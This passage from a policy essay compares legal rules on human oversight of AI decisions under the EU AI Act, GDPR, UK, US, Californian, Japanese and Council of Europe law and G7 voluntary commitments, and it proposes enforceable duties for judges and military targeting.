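The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in security camera footage with a police database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The system's logs must also identify those people.

The word "separately" matters because two reviewers can catch more errors when neither sees the other's answer. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches and each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about four. If the second reviewer sees the first's answer and always agrees, both will confirm all 20. Even with separate reviews, the true figure would probably fall between four and 20, because a face that resembles the suspect's will mislead both reviewers. Uber's two reviewers also had to agree,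 but the appeal court did not consider that sufficient on its own.

EU or national law can drop the second reviewer in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. This exception covers the authorities most likely to arrest someone over a match. A separate rule in Article 26 still bars police from taking a decision that harms someone solely because software recognised them in a recording.

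### Courts, police and armies

Whether Articles 14 and 26 apply depends mostly on what the system is for.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Estimating for police or prisons how likely someone is to reoffend, based on more than a profile | High-risk |
| Assessing for police how reliable a piece of evidence is | High-risk |
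| Helping a judge to research facts and law or apply the law to a case | High-risk |
| Removing names from judgments before publication | Not high-risk |
| Selecting targets with software used only by the military | Outside the Act |

The line between the first two rows is uncertain. A parole score is a form of profiling, and a prison could say that its staff also consider the prisoner's record and behaviour. If the staff merely confirm the score, a prisoner could argue that the assessment rests on profiling alone. A court would then have to examine the staff's work, much as the Amsterdam judges examined the work of Uber's staff.

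The preamble to the EU AI Act takes a similar position on judges to the G7 leaders' statement at Apulia. It says that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. The Act's binding articles regulate the software and the people who oversee it, but leave it to national law to require that a judge make the decision, as Italian law does.

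The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. It therefore does not require human oversight when an army uses an image-recognition program to find people to attack, but it does apply if a police force starts using the same program to look for burglars.

### Dates and fines

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, including those in courts and policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were late.

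The Act gave public authorities more time, until 2 August 2030, to bring high-risk systems already in use into compliance, unless a significant change in design triggers the duties earlier. A prison service could therefore keep using an existing risk tool for years before anyone checks it against Article 14.

A provider or deployer that violates its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. For banned systems, the maximum rises to €35 million or 7%. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a ministry that ignores Article 26 may face no fine.

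### Rules outside the EU

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. This brings the statute closer to the question the Amsterdam judges asked. But the Act also reversed the default, so companies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rule survives mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a government could set a proper minimum or accept a cursory check.

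The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the current US federal rules in an April 2025 memorandum to agencies. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, train operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

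The "principal basis" standard is narrower than the one in Canada's directive, which covers any score an officer sees. An agency could avoid the rules by describing a score as one factor among several. Its chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems or state courts, which handle most American criminal cases. Someone wronged by an agency can't sue on the basis of the memorandum alone.

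California goes further for employees. A law of September 2026 prohibits employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. The governor had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, partly because it would have required notices from businesses that used quite harmless tools. The new law's effect depends largely on what a manager must do for a decision not to count as made by AI "alone".

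Separate regulations under California's privacy law define human involvement well. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, larger businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions about jobs, loans or housing, or in some cases appeal to a qualified person. Businesses have to comply from January 2027. Uber's investigators in Kraków might have met the first condition, but the company would have needed evidence of the other two.

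Japan promotes AI and relies on voluntary cooperation. Under its 2025 AI law, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the law sets no fines. Separate guidelines recommend human-centred AI and human judgment where appropriate. This approach can work well with companies that care about their reputation with officials. It offers little to an employee whose company ignores the advice, and Japan's data protection law has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22 that she could use instead.

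The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure adequate oversight of AI systems, document those that can seriously affect human rights, and let people challenge decisions that AI made or substantially informed. The last duty is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions by a judge who relied substantially on an AI-generated score. However, states can choose how to address AI use by private companies, and the treaty excludes national defence.

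The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence binds only states that ratify it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The US, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have all signed, but signing alone doesn't oblige them to carry out the convention's duties.

### The six questions

| Rule | Who must act? | What must they do? | To what standard? | Shown by what evidence? | Checked by whom? | With what remedy? |
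|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whoever controls the data processing | Avoid solely automated significant decisions, or provide human intervention under an exception | More than symbolic involvement, according to case law | The controller must be able to demonstrate compliance | Data protection authorities and courts | Fines, orders and compensation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Build in oversight and assign capable staff | "Effectively" overseen | Technical documents and logs | National authorities | Fines, and orders to correct or withdraw the system |
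| UK data law (2025) | Whoever controls the data processing | Provide information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | "Meaningful" involvement, or the decision counts as automated | The controller must be able to demonstrate compliance | The data protection regulator and courts | Fines, orders and compensation |
| US federal memorandum (2025) | Federal agencies | Test and oversee high-impact AI | "Suitable" oversight | Impact assessments and records of waivers | The agency itself and OMB | The agency must stop using the system |
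| Californian rules (2026–27) | Employers, and larger businesses under the privacy rules | Not fire people by AI alone, and offer an opt-out or appeal | Under the privacy rules, an informed reviewer with authority | Under the privacy rules, risk assessments | For the privacy rules, mainly the state privacy agency | For the privacy rules, civil penalties |
| Japan's AI law (2025) | Government and businesses | Cooperate on responsible use | Guidelines | No fixed record | Government | Advice |
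| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Ensure oversight and a way to contest decisions | Adequate for the context and risk | Records for affected people, and reports by states | National bodies and a conference of member states | Remedies under national law |

Japan's row looks most like the rows for the G7's declarations. The EU and UK rows have an answer in every column, but the third and fourth answers are still weak. The terms "meaningful" and "effectively" become precise only after many cases, and a company can document that it has a reviewer much more easily than it can document how well she does her work.

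### Where enforcement stops

Courts are among the hardest places to enforce these rules. Data protection authorities can't supervise how judges process personal data when acting in their judicial capacity, and AI Act inspectors must not interfere with judicial work either. Without these limits, a government could use inspectors to pressure judges. But the limits also leave defendants dependent on appeal courts, which usually see only the judge's written reasons.

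Another exemption under the AI Act depends on the provider's own assessment. A system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the maker of a parole score couldn't claim it. The maker of a program that summarises case files might claim that summaries are preparatory, although leaving a fact out of a summary can change a judge's mind as easily as a score can.

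The AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months at minimum, so they may be gone by the time someone needs them. In the Uber case, French drivers complained in 2020 about events that began in 2018, and the Dutch authority decided in 2026. If Uber had kept comparable logs for only six months, many would have disappeared before the first complaint. Automatic logs also usually show what the software did, but an investigator needs to know what the human reviewer opened, how long she spent and what she changed. Except for biometric matches, the Act doesn't require logs to name the reviewer.

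A six-year wait also suggests that large cases strain the authorities, although cooperation between two countries and a company's defence take time too. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that staff at data protection authorities across the EU complained of too few people for their growing workload. The AI Act gives many of these authorities more work. Several member states had not chosen their AI Act authorities by the August 2025 deadline.

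Because regulators have few staff, they are pushed towards cases like the Uber fine, where nobody reviewed the decision. To prove that a reviewer was one in name only, an authority has to interview employees, compare many files and perhaps plant errors to test whether the reviewer catches them. A company that wants to avoid a fine cheaply may therefore do better by hiring a few people to click "approve" than by improving its software. Regulators could make this less worthwhile by requiring companies to report review times and separate rates of correct and incorrect overrides, then inspecting the offices with the most unusual figures.

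### Do strict duties cost too much?

Critics of these laws have a strong argument that human review slows decisions. If a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and each takes twenty minutes to review, the lender needs 417 full-time reviewers. Applicants would wait longer and pay for the reviewers through higher interest rates. An online platform that suspects fraud may also need to act before anyone has time to investigate, because a driver with a stolen account can cheat many passengers in one evening.

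Human review can also reduce accuracy when reviewers of an accurate program add more errors than they correct. A law that makes a lender add such reviewers harms some of the applicants it is meant to protect. Small companies may also give up a useful program because they can't afford the lawyers and documentation needed to comply, which leaves decisions to employees who may be tired and whose decisions AI laws don't cover.

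The objection that human review is too slow is weaker against the actual rules than against a requirement to review every decision. If a lender can use the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, staff need to intervene only when an applicant asks. Suppose the program refuses 3,000 of 10,000 applicants and a tenth of those refused object. At twenty minutes each, the 300 reviews would take about 13 employees one full working day. Reviews on request don't help wrongly refused applicants who don't object, so the lender should also check a random sample of refusals.

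For suspected fraud, a law could let a company block a driver immediately but require a person to hear the driver's side within 24 hours. If nobody did, the company would have to lift the block. Some innocent drivers would still lose a day's income, but the company could compensate them. Uber defended its fraud suspensions by saying they were usually brief; under such a law, drivers could enforce the 24-hour limit.

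The accuracy argument is stronger, but an average error rate doesn't show whether a particular person's file contains someone else's debts. The woman in the SCHUFA case wanted to correct her data, and a program can't find a false entry by applying its formula more consistently. She needed an explanation and someone with the authority to remove the entry, which can both be provided without having a person review every score.

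If the data are right and a tested program does better alone, a blanket duty to review each case is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. A legislator could let the lender automate those decisions after an independent test with planted errors, as long as people can still appeal. If the test showed that the reviewers help, the lender would have to keep them and give them enough time. A legislator who accepts the dignity argument would still require a judge for a prison sentence, however accurate the program was.

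## Checking a voluntary commitment and making it enforceable

No regulator can fine a G7 government for ignoring its own communiqué. Outsiders can still check on the G7's promises about AI by reading what companies report under the Hiroshima process and the scores that researchers in Toronto give governments after each summit.

### What companies report

In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was following the voluntary Hiroshima code. In response, the OECD opened a public questionnaire in February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's eleven actions, and any organisation that develops, deploys or provides advanced AI may answer them.

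In the original version, the OECD asked how an organisation deals with misuse after release, and whether it publishes documents on the appropriate and inappropriate uses of its systems. A company could answer that nobody should use its model to decide on parole without a judge, but that answer wouldn't show whether any customer follows the advice.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). Model developers, application developers and deployers can now focus on the questions most relevant to their role. The form is simpler for small firms and takes account of AI agents.

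Participation has grown. The first round produced 25 reports, and by 30 November 2026 the OECD listed 60, from about 44 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. However, of the more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use the new version, only about twenty had a 2026 report on the list by then. Amazon, Mistral AI and Capgemini were among those without one. They may still be preparing theirs, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

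The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" participants' answers, and that recognizing a participant doesn't certify that it complies with the code. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the reports need stronger verification and that it is unclear who they are for. A false public statement can still be illegal, for example under US rules against deceiving consumers or investors, so a large company has some reason to be careful.

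In an OECD analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) examined the first 20 reports. The reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, according to *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025). On oversight, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* mentions staff training, incident response plans and, at some companies, board supervision. These arrangements let managers oversee how a company handles AI risk, but they don't involve the people who approve a criminal sentence or a military strike.

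The OECD also found that companies with consumer products often publish their documentation, while those that sell to other organisations often share it only with clients. Most suppliers of courts and armies are of the second kind, so a ministry may know a parole tool's error rate when the prisoner and his lawyer do not.

No army, ministry or court is on the list. A prison service that uses a risk tool is a deployer, so a G7 government could instruct its own prison service to fill in the form without waiting for a treaty or a new law. The most useful additions to the form would be how long each review takes and what share of planted errors staff catch.

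The framework is a worse fit for armies. Jagtiani and Sabatino (2024) point out in *G7-led Principles for Military AI Governance* that the Hiroshima principles and code contain no specific language on defence. Safran.AI, a French company whose software analyses satellite images for armed forces, pledged to report but wasn't on the November list.

### How researchers score governments

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has published annual compliance reports since 1996. It picks about twenty commitments from each summit and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. It then averages the marks and converts them to a percentage:

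percentage = (average + 1) / 2 × 100

A result of 50% can therefore mean that every member complied partially, or that half complied fully and half not at all.

The group assessed 20 of the 469 commitments made at Apulia. *The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2024) counts 24 commitments on AI, of which the group assessed one. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the 148 commitments made at Kananaskis, including two on AI.

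| Summit | Commitment on AI | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apulia, 2024 | Make AI foster inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | +0.88 | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Keep investing in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | +0.75 | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI for secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains | +0.75 | 88% |

Neither report scored a commitment on judges, military AI or human oversight.

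In its Apulia score, the G7 Research Group gave +1 to any member that took at least four "strong actions" towards equal opportunities in AI-related work. Canada got +1, and its long list of actions includes a C$79 million grant to a telecoms company for 5G and AI research. The United States also got +1, although the Trump administration had repealed President Biden's executive order on AI and replaced the rules on how federal agencies use it.

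An action that contradicts the commitment can score −1 under the scoring rules. The analysts decided that these changes didn't directly undermine equal opportunities, and gave weight to a new order on AI education. Their decision is defensible, but a stricter reader could have given the United States −1, which would have lowered the average from 94% to 81%.

So the 94% score means that most members took several relevant actions within eleven months of the summit. It doesn't show whether they acted because of the summit, or whether workers had more equal opportunities afterwards. Members can get full marks without achieving the intended outcome, as all eight did for supporting a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine while the war in Gaza was still going on.

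The group does give low scores. The average for all assessed commitments fell from +0.83 for Apulia to +0.61 for Kananaskis, and a promise to draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals got −0.38. *G7 France*, a book on the Evian summit, puts members' long-term average compliance with digital commitments at 74%, compared with 78% overall.

Counting actions would work badly for the Apulia sentence on judges, because it is a prohibition. A government that had never allowed AI in its courts would have kept the commitment, but might score −1 for lack of activity. Another could get +1 for issuing guidelines and funding a pilot project, even if its judges followed every risk score. The researchers write separate criteria for each commitment, so they could avoid this problem by assessing how judges use the tools. However, they rely on public information, and governments rarely publish this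 information.

### What soft law has achieved

Defenders of soft law say it is fast, and the G7's code was, partly because it avoided hard choices. The G7 launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and finished the code by the end of October, though the questionnaire took another fifteen months. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's oversight duties won't apply to courts until December 2027. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, describes the G7 code as high-level principles rather than specific requirements.

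A government with legal powers can also act faster than a declaration can take effect. The US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 took effect immediately. Within a week, the G7 leaders at Evian had agreed to share evaluations of AI models, as Bitter reports, but that promise depends on each of them acting on it.

Soft law can also give countries a shared vocabulary. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both define an "AI system" in nearly the same words as the OECD, so a company doesn't have to work out from scratch in each place whether the rules cover its product. This worked because the OECD had written a usable definition, whereas the term "human-centred" has spread just as widely without becoming any clearer.

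Parliaments sometimes turn voluntary texts into statutes. In 1996 a Canadian standards body published a voluntary privacy code, and in 2000 parliament copied it into a schedule of its privacy law. The legislators had to add that the word "should" in the schedule creates no obligation. A G7 communiqué enacted as it stands might also contain wording that doesn't bind anyone.

The Italian government approved its bill reserving decisions to magistrates in April 2024, before the G7 justice ministers met in Venice and the leaders met in June. The G7 sentence may therefore have come from the Italian bill, so the resulting law can't safely be counted as another success for the G7.

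Governments can also make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into contracts. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers recommended guidelines for buying AI, mainly to speed up its adoption. Self-declarations are a weak basis for such contracts. The Pentagon required suppliers to follow a government cybersecurity guideline and at first let them certify themselves. In 2019 its inspector general found that suppliers weren't following the guideline consistently, and the Pentagon later introduced outside assessments. A court buying AI would make the same mistake if it accepted a Hiroshima report as proof of quality.

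Finally, soft law can bring in states that would not sign a binding agreement, as the first REAIM text did with the US and China, though neither endorsed the latest one. Companies may also benefit from voluntary reporting. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants said the process had brought them internal benefits.

The best precedent is probably the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989. Its standards against money laundering are not a treaty, but assessors examine each country, publish ratings and list those with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then become warier of doing business in the listed countries, and governments change their laws to get off the list. The Hiroshima framework has no assessors, ratings or list of laggards.

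### When declarations replace laws

Critics fear that a declaration does harm by making a law seem unnecessary. This is hard to prove for AI, because nobody can know which laws parliaments would otherwise have passed. The US, for example, might have opposed treaty negotiations in Geneva even without voluntary exchanges to propose instead.

An older voluntary commitment, on car emissions, is easier to judge. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the EU held off legislating. In 2008 the average was still about 154 grams. The EU then passed a law that set a limit of 130 grams for 2015, backed by fines, and the official average that year was about 120. Laboratory tests exaggerated the improvement, but the law probably still worked better than the voluntary promise.

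The carmakers' promise included a number and a date, so everyone could see that they had missed it. The Apulia passages have neither, so a government could cite them for decades without anyone being able to show that they had failed. The G7 could reduce this risk by agreeing that members will legislate if, for example, their courts still have no tested procedure for using risk scores by a set date.

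Binding law can also make soft law more effective. Hersey notes that companies in the first Hiroshima reports emphasised that EU legislation influences how they govern AI. Some of what they reported voluntarily may therefore be work they were already doing to comply with the law.

### The two Apulia passages as duties

A duty to protect judges' decisions should bind the institution that supplies the software as well as the judge. It could read as follows:

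> A court or prison service may give a judge an AI system's score, recommendation or draft ruling in a case about a person's liberty only if an independent test in the past two years has shown that judges decide at least as well with the system as without it. The judge must record a provisional view before seeing the output, and give reasons for the decision that do not rely on that output. The person concerned must receive any score, recommendation or AI summary before the hearing. If the court cannot show that it met these conditions, a different judge must hear the case again at that person's request.

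The military duty has to cover software that proposes targets as well as weapons that select their own:

> Before an armed force attacks a target proposed by an AI system, an analyst who has not seen the system's assessment must confirm from the original, dated data that the target is military, and a named commander must approve the attack. Before the force uses a weapon that selects its own targets, a named commander must set the type of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon must not attack outside those limits. The force must keep the data, the software version, the rejected proposals and the time of each review for ten years. Inspectors outside the chain of command must examine a random sample of attacks every year, and every attack that may have harmed civilians. If records are missing, the force must stop using the system until the inspectors approve its return, and the state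 must compensate any civilians the attack harmed.

| Question | Judges | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The court or prison service, and the judge | The analyst, the commander and the armed force |
| What must they do? | Test the system, disclose its output and record a provisional view | Check and approve each proposed target, or set limits for a weapon that selects its own |
| To what standard? | Decisions at least as good as without the system, and reasons that stand without it | The laws of war, applied to original and dated data |
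| Shown by what evidence? | The test report, a time-stamped note and a copy of the output | The data, software version, rejected proposals and review times |
| Checked by whom? | An appeal court in each case, and a council of judges for the tests | Inspectors outside the chain of command |
| With what remedy? | A new hearing before a different judge | Suspension of the system, and compensation |

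The judge's duty requires a human in the loop. The military duty requires one only for targets that software proposes to a commander, so a ship's gun could still shoot down missiles by itself within limits an officer had set.

The analyst also needs to check some buildings that the system did not propose. Otherwise, she will know what the system concluded whenever she is asked to check a building.

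### Who could adopt them, and what they could not see

National parliaments could write the duty on judges into law. In the US, state legislatures, or the state supreme courts that make rules of procedure, would have to do most of this. The EU can set minimum rules on defendants' rights. The G7 can't legislate, but its leaders could promise to introduce bills by a fixed date, and the Venice Justice Group could compare the results.

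Judicial independence limits who may check compliance. If ministry officials could read provisional notes, they could find out which judges were inclined to release prisoners the government wanted to keep in jail. This is another reason to keep the notes sealed unless there is an appeal. A council of judges should run the tests and publish whether each court's judges tend to follow the machine, without giving results for individual judges. French law already forbids using judges' names to analyse or compare their rulings.

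A defence minister could issue the military duty as a directive within weeks, but a successor could withdraw it just as quickly. A statute would last longer. A CCW protocol could extend the part on weapons to other countries, but the expert group's definition leaves out software that only proposes targets. Jagtiani and Sabatino suggested a G7 task force on military AI, with a one-year mandate and a definition that would also cover decision support. The task force could prepare a common text. Jagtiani and Sabatino also calculate that G7 countries accounted for almost 55% of world defence spending in 2023. If those countries bought only targeting software that keeps the required records, most large suppliers would have to build it.

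Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than judicial independence is in court. An image can reveal how good a satellite is, a target file can identify an informant, and an ally may refuse to let outsiders see what it has shared. Inspectors would need security clearance, and most of their findings would stay secret. Britain already has a similar system for surveillance. A commissioner who has been a senior judge inspects the intelligence agencies' files and publishes the number of serious errors. Under such a system, a bereaved family could get compensation without seeing the file.

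Inspectors wouldn't have to read everything. If a share p of the files lacks a proper check, the chance that a random sample of n files includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the files are defective, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one defective file. If only 1% are defective, the sample needs to be about 300 for the same chance. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves, because an army that chose it could leave out the defective files.

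### What governments would object to

Justice ministries would object to the cost. Suppose a region's judges use risk scores in 6,000 cases a year and spend five minutes on each provisional note. The notes would take 500 hours a year, about a third of one judge's working time, which is affordable. The tests would cost more, and small countries might have to share them.

A better objection is that strict conditions could keep out tools that help defendants, such as the risk score that made Utah's judges more lenient. "At least as well" has no fixed meaning until a legislature decides how to weigh unnecessary detention against crime, and many politicians would rather not say publicly how many people they would jail to prevent one offence.

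Armies would object that an independent check takes too long when a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town. The duty needs an exception that lets a commander attack at once if people would die during the delay, but requires the full check within a day. An army could then call every target urgent, so the inspectors should publish how often it uses the exception.

Governments would also say that their enemies won't accept such limits. But armies must obey the laws of war even when the enemy doesn't. Most of this duty is checking targets and keeping records, which may also avoid wasting munitions on the wrong building. Checking takes time, which is a disadvantage in a fast war, and a country fighting for survival might refuse to accept the delay.

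Some governments would also worry, though they are less likely to say so, that the records could help prosecutors after a war. But the records could also clear an officer who had examined the images carefully before an attack that went wrong. Without the records, a court would struggle to tell her from an officer who had pressed "approve" after 20 seconds.
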